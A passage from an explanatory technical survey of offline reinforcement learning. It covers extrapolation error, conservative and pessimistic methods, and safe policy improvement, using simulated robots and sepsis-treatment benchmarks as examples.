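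Ranking by the terminate rule alone would also be misleading, because masked BCQ would appear to nearly double the clinicians' survival rate, from 41.6% to 80.3%. Most of that difference comes from assuming that patients die whenever doctors give them an unusual treatment. Alif and colleagues describe the rule as a stress test and note that a rarely given treatment is not necessarily unsafe.

The 77% survival rate does not show that rare doses are safe for other patients. Doctors may have given those doses for reasons that the 713 states do not capture, and a learned policy could give them to patients for whom those reasons don't apply.

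The clinicians' upper bound of 89.2% is also far above their recorded survival of 77%. If the recorded figure replaced their interval, the best policy would lead by about ten points, but its figure is only a model's estimate, and the optimizer's curse may have inflated it.

The share of patients who would receive a rare dose is probably more useful to a clinician than the lower bound. It shows how much of a policy's estimated benefit depends on treatments with little or no evidence, and the clinician can then check which ones they are.

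Further assumptions can narrow the intervals. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that average outcomes change smoothly between similar cases. In two partly simulated examples, this assumption gave tighter bounds that still contained the true value. In sepsis, one could assume that survival changes only slightly between neighbouring dose levels. This could fail for a treatment with a sharp safety limit, like the dose in Bastani and colleagues' example whose benefit suddenly falls to zero.

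### Why the threshold is 20

The interval also depends on how many records a dose needs to count as supported. The AI Clinician's developers had required five. When Choudhary and colleagues built a version of ICU-Sepsis with that threshold, the best policy had a survival rate of 96%, compared with 77% in the records. Stays under this policy averaged 24.8 steps instead of 13.3. The researchers suspect the policy exploited rare doses that had happened to be followed by good outcomes. To test this, they made random sets of supported doses unavailable and found that results varied more with a threshold of five than with one of 20.

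Raising the threshold to 20 reduced the best survival rate to 87.5%. That would still cut deaths by almost half compared with the records, so the estimate may still be too high.

Using 2,000 hospital stays from the sepsis simulator, Alif and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 5 to 20 reduced the share of certified comparisons that were wrong from 23.2% to 6.2%. But it also reduced the share of comparisons that could be certified from 72.5% to 43.1%, and in one sample the number of states with any supported action fell from 184 to 87. With 10,000 stays, raising the threshold reduced the error rate only slightly, from 7.9% to 7.5%.

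Any fixed threshold creates an abrupt change. The benchmark treats probabilities based on 21 observations as exact and discards those based on 20. If 20 different patients received a dose and none died in the next step, the 95% upper limit for the risk of death would be about 14%, yet the terminate rule sets that risk at 100%. Twenty observations may come from fewer than 20 patients, because one patient can be in the same state several times. Alif and colleagues recommend publishing the counts where data agreements allow, which would let researchers set less extreme limits for doses just below the threshold.

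Whether a dose counts as rare also depends on the size of the database and how finely researchers divide patients into states. Many more doses would pass the threshold if the database had twice as many patients, even if doctors treated everyone as before, and fewer would pass if researchers used twice as many states.

Some newer benchmarks do not use counts. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks, trained on individual patients' records, with simplified equations for physiology to predict how each patient would respond to treatment. Such a model can predict the response to any dose, including doses the patient never received. It still has to fill in what the records lack, but it has no list of supported doses to show where it has done so.

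## Simulated robots: what happens when a learner values actions it has not seen

ICU-Sepsis uses a stated rule to fill in the effects of rare doses. A neural network that estimates action values has no stated rule for filling gaps, but it still returns a value for any action, including those missing from the records. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) studied the consequences on simulated robots, where researchers can run a finished policy and compare its actual reward with the estimate. They found that a standard learner trained only on another learner's records did much worse than the learner that produced those records.

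### Two learners, one set of records

The main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for hopping forward without falling. The learner was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two neural networks. One estimates the action values Q(s, a). The other learns to output the action with the highest estimate, because the joint torques vary continuously and the program can't compare every possible action.

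In each experiment, one DDPG learner controlled the robot and produced the records. A second one, starting from random weights, trained on those records without ever moving the robot. The researchers used three kinds of records and repeated each experiment with five random seeds:

- **All of a learner's experience.** The first learner trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the second then trained on everything it had recorded.
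- **Shared experience.** Both learners trained at the same time on the same growing set of records.
- **Expert records.** A fully trained policy produced a million steps of good hopping.

The second learner did significantly worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew far beyond the true values. When trained on expert records, it soon chose actions the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

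The shared-experience result is the most informative because there was a large gap between the two learners in every trial, even though they used the same algorithm and the same data. This is probably because only the first learner tried the actions it overvalued, so the new data revealed its mistakes but not the second learner's.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where existing methods did worse than the policy that produced the data. However, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. Those tasks have so few possible situations and movements that random actions cover them well.

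### From an unseen action to every earlier state

Extrapolation error is error in the values a learner assigns to actions that are rare or absent in the records. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate it with an example that has two states, A and B. From either state, the action "go" leads to B and the action "back" leads to A. The only reward is 1, for moving from A to B, so the best policy alternates between the two actions. The records contain one example of "go" in A and one of "back" in B, the same choices the best policy would make.

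Suppose a learner estimates the value of an action from the nearest recorded example of the same action. Each action has only one example, so the learner gives "go" the same value in B as in A, although "go" earns nothing in B. With γ = 0.99, the error then spreads as follows:

1. On the first pass, the learner estimates immediate rewards, which are 1 for "go" and 0 for "back".
2. On the second pass, it needs the value of the best action in B. It picks "go", which never occurs there, because the estimate of 1 is higher than the 0 for "back". The target for "go" in A becomes 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.
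3. On the third pass, the learner uses 1.99 as the value of "go" in B, and the target rises to 2.97.
4. The estimates eventually settle at 100 for "go" and 99 for "back".

Starting in A and alternating has a true value of 50.3. The learned policy has an estimated value of 100, but its true value is 1 because it chooses "go" everywhere, earns a single reward of 1, and then stays in B forever.

If the learner also overestimated "go" in B by 2% relative to "go" in A, each pass would multiply the previous estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 before adding the reward. The estimates would then grow without limit, much as they did in some of the Hopper experiments.

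In a longer chain of states, the error travels backward one decision at a time. An excess of 4 in one state adds 3.96 to the estimate one step earlier and still adds 2.4 fifty steps earlier. Fujimoto and colleagues express this with an equation for the error ε in the value of a policy π:

ε(s, a) = Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)] · [r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) · ε(s′, π(s′))

The first sum is the error from misjudging where the action leads, and the second is the error carried over from the next states. The simulation lemma splits the error in a similar way, but it is useful only if every estimated transition is reasonably accurate, and P̂ can be anything for an action with no records.

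Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions favours the positive ones, as in the optimizer's curse. In the two-state example, more records of the same kind would not help, because they would still not show what "go" does in B.

### Choosing only among recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that occur in the records. In a table, batch-constrained Q-learning uses the target

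r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in s′

In the two-state example, "back" is the only recorded action in B, so the learner finds the best policy. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if actions have no random effects and the records consist of complete trajectories, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. When outcomes are random, as in medicine, one record of an action is not enough to know its effects, and the guarantee does not hold.

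For continuous movements, hardly any action occurs twice in exactly the same state. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) therefore trains a generative model, a network that proposes actions resembling the recorded ones. The model proposes n actions, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the policy picks the result with the highest estimated value:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, for i = 1, …, n

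Here aᵢ is a proposed action and ξ is its adjustment. The method imitates the records when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when n is very large and the adjustment has no limit.

BCQ also keeps two estimates of each action value and uses 0.75 times the lower plus 0.25 times the higher. If the two estimates are 6 and 10, it uses 7 instead of the average, 8. The networks' estimates tend to differ more for unfamiliar states, so this weighting lowers the value of actions that lead to them.

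BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in all of the main experiments, though plain imitation did better than BCQ on expert records. BCQ was also trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. It did much better than this noisy expert, while both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly. Increasing Φ on expert records lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

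### Lowering the values of unusual actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but make unusual ones look worse. Let β be the behaviour policy, μ the policy that the learner currently favours, and y the usual target. Conservative Q-learning chooses Q to minimise

α · (average Q under μ − average Q under β) + ½ · average of (Q − y)²

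The last term fits the records as usual. The first term pushes down the values of actions that the learner favours and pushes up the values of actions that the records contain, with a strength set by α. In a table, the solution for each update is

Q(s, a) = y − α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

If the behaviour policy chose an action 10% of the time and the learner would always choose it, the action's estimated value drops by α × (1/0.1 − 1) = 9α. If the behaviour policy chose it half the time, the estimate drops by only α. The estimated value of an action that the learner never chooses rises by α, so some individual estimates can be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's overall estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

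The table shows scores for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The ordinary learner is soft actor-critic, a method related to DDPG.

| Source of the records | Ordinary learner | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Partly trained policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
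| Random policy and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

The ordinary learner did far better with random records than with expert ones. Random records show the results of many different movements, including bad ones. With expert records, the learner has to guess the results of movements the expert did not make. This matters for medicine because most records there come from competent clinicians and so resemble the expert's.

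Conservative Q-learning also did better than imitation on most tasks with a simulated robotic hand, but its scores were often still low. Learning from human demonstrations, it scored at best 9.9 for opening a door and 0.35 for moving a ball. On one pen-turning dataset, imitation did better, scoring 56.9 against 40.3 for the better of two versions of conservative Q-learning.

The reduction depends on how often the behaviour policy chose an action relative to the alternatives, so an action chosen 10 times out of 100 gets the same reduction as one chosen 1,000 out of 10,000, unless the user changes α. The method can also penalise good actions because they are rare. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random records for two simulated robots and found that the method's performance fell as the random share rose, probably because the expert's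 actions became rarer and so received a larger penalty.

### A penalty that shrinks with the count

Pessimism in the statistical sense bases the penalty on the number of records. For a single decision among A actions, Chen and colleagues subtract

b(a) = √(2 · ln(4A/δ) / N(a))

from the average recorded reward of action a. N(a) is the number of times the action occurs in the records, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The formula assumes that the true average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

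Suppose there are two actions and δ = 0.1, so that the penalty is 2.96/√N.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 400 | 4 |
| Average recorded reward | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Penalty | 0.15 | 1.48 |
| Pessimistic value | 0.55 | −0.53 |

An ordinary learner would choose action 2, but a pessimistic one would choose action 1. The caution is reasonable because the average for action 2 has a standard error of 0.5. Even if action 2's true value were only 0.50, there would be an 18% chance of seeing an average of 0.95 or more. The pessimistic learner would choose action 2 only if it had at least 56 records with the same average.

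Pessimism can still be wrong, since action 2 may really be worth 0.95. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most twice the best action's penalty. This limit is 0.30 if action 1 is best but 2.96 if action 2 is best, which is no help when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is useful only if the records contain enough examples of the best action, but the other actions can be rare.

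For sequences of decisions, pessimistic value iteration applies a penalty at every update:

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′|s, a) · V(s′) − b(s, a), 0 }

where V(s′) is the highest Q in state s′. The low value of a rarely recorded action now spreads to earlier states in the same way as an overestimate would. The policy therefore avoids actions with few records and also avoids earlier actions that lead to states where all the choices have few records.

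A simple version of the penalty is proportional to 1/((1−γ)√N(s, a)). A more precise version uses the estimated variance of the next state's value, so the penalty is smaller when the possible next states are about equally good. This method achieves the sample size given in the catalogue case.

Counts are of little use for a robot whose exact state never recurs. One substitute is to train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, although the networks can agree on a wrong value for an action missing from the training data. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this approach on expert records with groups of 4 and 10 networks, training the policy to choose actions on which the networks agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still departed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

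### A guarantee without full coverage

Older guarantees for batch methods assumed concentrability, meaning that the records cover the states and actions of every possible policy up to some fixed ratio. Hospital records would have to cover even policies that no doctor would consider. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) does not rely on this assumption.

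Their method estimates how often each state-action pair occurs and replaces the value of any pair below a threshold b with zero, the lowest value possible in their setting. The target becomes

r + γ · max [ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′)]

where ζ is 1 for pairs at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. They also analyse a version that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Leaving out constants and the terms for imperfect models, the value of that version's policy falls short of a comparison policy's by at most about

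(U/b) · V_max · √(ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n) / (1−γ)³ + V_max · ε/(1−γ)

Here n is the number of records, V_max is the largest possible value, and U is an upper limit on how concentrated any policy's visits can be. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies that the method can choose from, and δ again sets the probability that the bound fails. The comparison policy can be any policy that spends at most a share ε of its steps on pairs below the threshold, where later steps count less toward the share.

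The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that the records cover well, and it is near-optimal if they cover an optimal policy. A lower threshold allows comparison with more policies but makes the first term larger.

The guarantee still assumes independent records, an accurate estimate of how often each pair occurs, and a class of value functions that can represent the result of each update. The possible shortfall can also be large. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)³ is a million. If V_max is 100, a comparison policy that spends 0.1% of its steps outside the well-covered pairs adds 10 to the possible shortfall. The result supports the design of the method more than the safety of any particular policy.

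The threshold applies to the state and action together, whereas BCQ uses only the action's estimated probability in a given state. If a state occurs once in the records, the action taken there has an estimated probability of 100%, even though the records contain little information about it. In small examples, Liu and colleagues found that this flaw could make earlier methods perform worse as the number of records grew, because rare events began to appear in the data and the methods relied on value estimates based on only a few occurrences. Performance recovered with very large datasets.

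The researchers repeated the comparison on Hopper with 100,000 noisy expert steps. BCQ first learned a good policy, but the policy collapsed as training continued. Ignoring the value of the least typical 2% of states prevented this. The next case covers a different approach, which is to keep the baseline policy wherever records are scarce.

### When the data needed grow exponentially

Large problems require value functions that generalise between states, and good generalisation can be harder to guarantee than one might expect. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider a learner that describes every state and action by d numbers, called features. They make two assumptions that seem generous:

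1. The true value of every policy is an exact weighted sum of the features, Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a), with one set of weights per policy and time step.
2. The records vary as evenly as possible across all d features at every step.

For a single decision, ordinary regression would then need only a moderate number of records. For H decisions, Wang and colleagues prove that any method needs at least the order of

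(d/2)^H

records on some problem of this kind, even to estimate the value of one given policy to within a constant error with 90% probability. With 10 features and 10 decisions, this is about 10 million. With 20 decisions, it is about 95 trillion.

This result is consistent with the much smaller sample sizes for tables, because covering every feature is different from covering every state and action. The difficult problems have only two actions and a modest number of states, so counting would work if the records contained every state-action pair often enough. But some pairs are missing, so the learner has to infer their values from the features, and each step backward can multiply the error. If the error doubled at each step, it would be about a million times larger after 20 steps. Under the simulation lemma, by contrast, new errors only add up.

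The lower bound describes the worst case, and typical robot or hospital problems may be easier. Researchers can avoid it if the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions, such as the one Liu and colleagues impose on their value functions. But they usually cannot check such conditions from the records. Good features and varied data are therefore not enough to make a long-horizon estimate trustworthy.

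### A billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether very large datasets would solve the problem in practice. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks included rearranging eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a large maze. They made learning easier by giving exact measurements instead of camera images, ensuring good coverage, and removing test goals unlike those in the data.

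None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% even as the data increased. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but did not solve them either.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a task like a combination lock. It has up to 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct action that moves the learner forward and one wrong action that sends it back to the start. The records covered all the actions evenly, so gaps in the data could not have caused any errors. The value estimates still became less accurate further from the goal, because each estimate depended on the estimate for the next state.

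An n-step target uses n recorded rewards before relying on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

With n = 64, information from the end of a 4,096-state chain passes through 64 estimates instead of 4,096. If each estimate added an error of 0.01, the total would be 0.64 instead of about 41. In the experiment, the 64-step version had much smaller value errors. Larger networks and slower training helped little or not at all.

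N-step targets also improved results substantially on the robot tasks. SHARSA, a new method that combines them with a policy for choosing intermediate goals, was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks. No method mastered all four, even with a billion transitions. More data alone did not remove the error, and shortening the horizon only reduced it.

Shortening the horizon can lead a learner to choose the wrong action, because an n-step target takes the recorded actions as given. Suppose action A leads to a state where the right next action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, while action B always earns 0.5. If the behaviour policy chose correctly after A only 20% of the time, the two-step average is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. A learner that uses these averages chooses B, although A followed by the right action is worth 1. More records from the same policy would not change this.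 *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy.

### Choosing the settings without trials

Every remedy has settings to choose, such as Φ in BCQ, α in conservative Q-learning, the threshold b, or the number of steps n. In a simulator, researchers can try several values and keep the one whose policy earns the most. A hospital cannot do this, so a method that works well only with the right setting may be of little use there.

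The choice of settings can matter a great deal. Fujimoto and colleagues used the same settings throughout, but slight changes sometimes made BCQ unstable on HalfCheetah. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, Liu and colleagues reported each method's results with the best threshold from a short list. The best threshold for their own method depended on how varied the records were.

How well a learner fits its own targets is a poor guide to how accurate its values are. In the combination-lock task, the one-step and 64-step versions fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Off-policy evaluation is more relevant, but picking the setting with the highest estimate brings back the optimizer's curse, as in the choice among the AI Clinician's 500 models.

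Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the number of records n₀ considered enough for a reliable estimate, then setting the threshold to b = n₀/n, where n is the total number of records. For 10,000 records and n₀ = 20, this gives 0.002. They then check how often the finished policy's choices pass the threshold in the recorded states, and lower the threshold if too few do. This check shows whether the method is ignoring too much of the data, but not whether the policy is good.

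In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie and colleagues (2022) proposed splitting a small dataset at random many times. Each candidate combination of method and settings is trained on one part of every split and its value is estimated on the other part. The combination with the highest average estimate is then chosen. Averaging makes the choice depend less on which patients land in the test part, but it cannot correct confounding or supply actions missing from the records.

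*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) re-examined how researchers compare these methods and found that many earlier studies had tuned their settings through extensive, undocumented trials in the simulator. Published rankings may therefore partly reflect how much tuning each method received. The paper proposes reporting results by the number of trials allowed, and the result with no trials is the relevant one for a hospital. It also introduces two new methods that outperformed established ones under this procedure.

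## Safe policy improvement: keeping current practice where data are thin

The pessimistic methods in the previous case always return some policy, even when the records cannot show that it beats what people already do. Safe policy improvement sets a stricter condition. A program may replace the baseline policy b with a new policy π only if

P( V^π ≥ V^b − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V^π and V^b are the true values of the learned policy and current practice from the start of an episode. The accepted probability of failure is δ, and the tolerated loss, ideally zero, is ζ. The probability is over the datasets that could have been collected, so if many hospitals each ran the method on their own records, at most a share δ of them should end up with a policy worse than their current practice by more than ζ. The condition applies to the average over patients, so a policy that meets it can still be worse for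 some of them.

### Testing one candidate

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, put a test between the search for a policy and its use:

1. The user chooses δ and a lowest acceptable value, normally an estimate of what the baseline achieves.
2. The program puts a fifth of the recorded trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
3. It searches the training set for the policy with the highest estimated value among those it predicts will pass the test.
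4. It uses importance sampling on the test set to compute a lower bound on that candidate's value. The true value should fall below the bound with a probability of at most δ.
5. If the bound reaches the acceptable value, the program returns the candidate. If not, it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

The program tests only one policy on the test set, because testing two and returning whichever passed could raise the risk of returning a bad one to 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two. "No Solution Found" means only that the test data could not show this candidate to be good enough, so a policy better than the baseline may still exist.

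With few trajectories, the search tends to find a candidate that does very well in training and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the baseline. If the mix is half and half and the baseline chooses an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time. The program picks the proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking on the rest.

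They compare three ways to compute the lower bound. The strictest makes no assumption about how the weighted returns are distributed. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies them by their importance weights, and cuts any result above a ceiling c down to c. It then takes the average and subtracts one margin for the spread and another equal to

7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

where m is the number of test trajectories. With δ = 0.05, c = 1 and 40 test trajectories, this second margin alone is 0.22, more than a fifth of the whole scale. With 720 test trajectories it is 0.012. Weighted returns can be much larger than 1, and a ceiling of 10 would make both figures ten times as large.

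One of the other two bounds uses a t-test, which assumes the average is normally distributed, and the other uses bootstrapping with 2,000 resamples. Both usually need less data, but their error rate can exceed δ, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

The main test was Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With δ = 0.05 and 50 trajectories, the strictest bound never allowed a change of policy. It allowed improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when the program also mixed in the baseline. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. In a repeated version, which collects new trajectories with each improved policy, the bootstrap bound could support an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. Policies worse than the baseline passed the test in fewer than 0.6% of cases, compared with the allowed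 5%, and none passed on a small grid task or an advertising task based on a large company's data.

In these tasks, the program had the exact probability of every recorded action, which hospitals do not have. Importance sampling over a long hospital stay also gives weight to very few patients. The program would therefore return "No Solution Found" for most candidates.

Even on Mountain Car, the choice of estimator can determine whether a test detects an improvement. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) requested 300 new trajectories per round, trained on 20 of them, and used the rest to test whether the learned policy was better than the one producing the data. Two of their three learning methods produced better policies. Weighted importance sampling failed to detect this in ten rounds. An estimated model detected it, as did a combined method that corrects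 a model with importance weights, in the fourth round for one of the learning methods. But a model can also show a gain that isn't real, as it did in the refugee simulations, so a test that relies on one is easier to pass partly because it depends on more assumptions.

### Copying the baseline where counts are low

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restrict the policy search itself. In their method, SPIBB, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. If a state-action pair occurs in the records fewer times than a set threshold, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does in that state. The program gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. It then recalculates the values and repeats the process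 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows a hypothetical state with three actions and a threshold of 20.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Number of records | 60 | 25 | 4 |
| Estimated value | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Plain optimisation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Plain optimisation always picks action 3, based on four records. SPIBB leaves the probability of action 3 at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to action 2. The estimated value of the state rises from 0.642 under the baseline to 0.684 under SPIBB.

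The gain of 0.042 comes from moving 0.7 of the probability from action 1 to action 2, so it does not depend on the value of action 3. If action 3 is really worth 0.30, the baseline is worth 0.582 and SPIBB 0.624, which is still 0.042 more, while plain optimisation gets 0.30. An error in the estimated value of a rare action affects the new policy and the baseline equally, so it cancels when they are compared. Over several steps it does not cancel exactly, because the new policy may visit this state more often than the baseline did. Even then, the estimate of 0.90 enters the values of earlier states with a weight of 0.1 under SPIBB, compared with 1 under plain optimisation.

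The gain still depends on action 2 being better than action 1. If the values are survival rates, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.11, so action 2 could easily be worse. With a threshold of 30, only action 1 would have enough records, and the policy would not change.

A variant lets the new policy give a rare action less probability than the baseline, but never more. If the four records of action 3 had averaged 0.30, the variant would drop that action and always choose action 2. It has no proven guarantee, but it outperformed the original in most of the experiments.

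### Average runs and the worst runs

Laroche and colleagues generated random datasets, used several methods to train a policy on each, and calculated each policy's true value. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the average value over all runs and over the worst 1%.

On a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, plain optimisation beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline made some moves so rarely that a large dataset contained them only once or twice, and plain optimisation relied on those few chance outcomes. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight losses with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. When the data came from a random policy instead, plain optimisation became safe with 100 trajectories, because every move then occurred often.

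The researchers also built a version for neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter with nine possible actions. The exact same state never recurs in this simulation, so they replaced counts with a measure of how many similar records exist. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) repeated the test with 1,000 datasets of each size. Scores run from −1 to 10, and "bottom 1%" is the score that 99% of the learned policies exceeded. The plain method is DQN with the Double Q-learning correction.

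| Method | Average, 3,000 records | Bottom 1%, 3,000 records | Average, 10,000 records | Bottom 1%, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.27 | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Plain method | −0.77 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| SPIBB, baseline known | 2.85 | 1.90 | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated | 2.29 | 1.43 | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline known | 2.99 | 2.31 | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated | 2.48 | 1.71 | 3.30 | 2.47 |

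With 10,000 records, the plain method beat the baseline in 7.6% of runs, and SPIBB with a known baseline beat it in 99.2%. The researchers had tuned the thresholds in the simulator.

Soft-SPIBB comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). It replaces the threshold with a budget. Each change in an action's probability costs more when the action has fewer records, and the total cost in a state must not exceed ε:

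Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is the estimated error for that action. Suppose e is 1/√N, with N the number of records. In the three-action example, SPIBB's change then costs 0.7 × (0.129 + 0.2) = 0.23. With the same budget, Soft-SPIBB would do better on paper by moving probability from action 1 to action 3, which would raise action 3 from 10% to about 47%. The softer rule did well on the helicopter, but it can rely heavily on an action with four records, which SPIBB rules out.

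### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust method considers every model whose transition probabilities and rewards lie within some margin of the estimates, with wider margins where there are fewer records. Its aim comes from the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010. In the version Laroche and colleagues use, the best policy is the one with the highest average value over the plausible models, among policies that are, with probability 1 − δ, no more than ζ worse than the baseline. This policy is too hard to compute directly, so robust methods usually maximise the value in the worst plausible model instead.

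Another option is to maximise the worst-case gain over the baseline, known as robust baseline regret. The two aims can lead to different choices, as in this hypothetical example with two plausible models:

| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Worst value | Worst gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.53 | +0.03 |

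Policy A has the best worst-case value, but it would perform much worse than the baseline if model 2 is correct. Policy B beats the baseline in both models.

On the 25-square grid, the policy with the best worst-case value did even worse than the one from plain optimisation. It stayed in the middle, where there were many records, rather than moving towards the goal, because there were too few records near the goal to rule out bad outcomes there. When the researchers added a safety test, the method returned the baseline for every dataset below 50,000 trajectories.

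Robust baseline regret avoids this problem in principle, since staying in the middle is clearly worse than the baseline. But Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proved in 2016 that finding the best policy by this measure is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly for large problems. SPIBB is a compromise that takes less computation. It optimises on the single estimated model and considers a policy only if the records can support its gain over the baseline.

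### Deferring to the clinician

A hospital would have trouble using SPIBB as it stands. In the three-action example, the hospital would have to give action 3 to a random 10% of patients, because doctors gave it that often in the past. The doctors presumably had reasons for choosing those patients, but the copied probability doesn't include them.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) leaves decisions to the clinician where data are thin. In each state, the method looks for actions that occur at least a set number of times in the records and whose average outcome is at least as good as the average for the whole state. States with such an action are decision points. In all other states, the program returns "DEFER", and the clinician decides as before.

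In the three-action example, the recorded average for the state is about 0.63. With a threshold of 20, action 2 meets both conditions and the method recommends it every time. With a threshold of 30, only action 1 has enough records. Its average is below 0.63, so the method defers.

For problems with a limited number of states, the method then plans across decision points. It treats everything the clinicians did between one decision point and the next as a single step, so rarely visited states in between still contribute data. For continuous measurements, it uses the outcomes of similar recorded cases and looks only one decision ahead, assuming that clinicians then return to ordinary practice.

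Sharma and colleagues applied the continuous version to intensive-care patients with repeated low blood pressure. The 16 actions combined four levels of fluid with four levels of vasopressors. They trained on 500 patient trajectories, with 28,944 transitions, and used 1,000 others for the final evaluation. With a threshold of 50 similar records, the method deferred more than 95% of the time. Its estimated value was higher than that of the clinicians' own policy, which was not true of SPIBB, conservative Q-learning or the thresholding method of Liu and colleagues.

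This policy makes so few recommendations that a doctor could review each one, which is a practical advantage over a policy that changes every dose. The evidence of benefit is weaker, because nobody has used the policy to treat patients. The estimate of its benefit comes from off-policy evaluation with an estimated behaviour policy, which the researchers expect to be inaccurate in parts of the data. They also tried several thresholds, so the optimizer's curse may have raised the estimated benefit. In a simulated grid, where the true values are known, the method had better worst-case results than the alternatives and similar average results.

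### Guarantees too loose for hospital records

SPIBB's guarantee allows a loss of up to

ζ = 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N_min) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − G

Here N_min is the threshold, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible value, and G is the estimated gain over the baseline.

ICU-Sepsis has 713 states, 25 actions and a maximum possible value of 1. With a threshold of 20, δ = 0.05 and an effective horizon of only 10 decisions, the first term is about 285, which makes the guarantee useless because no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would require more than 160 million records of each state-action pair that the policy may change.

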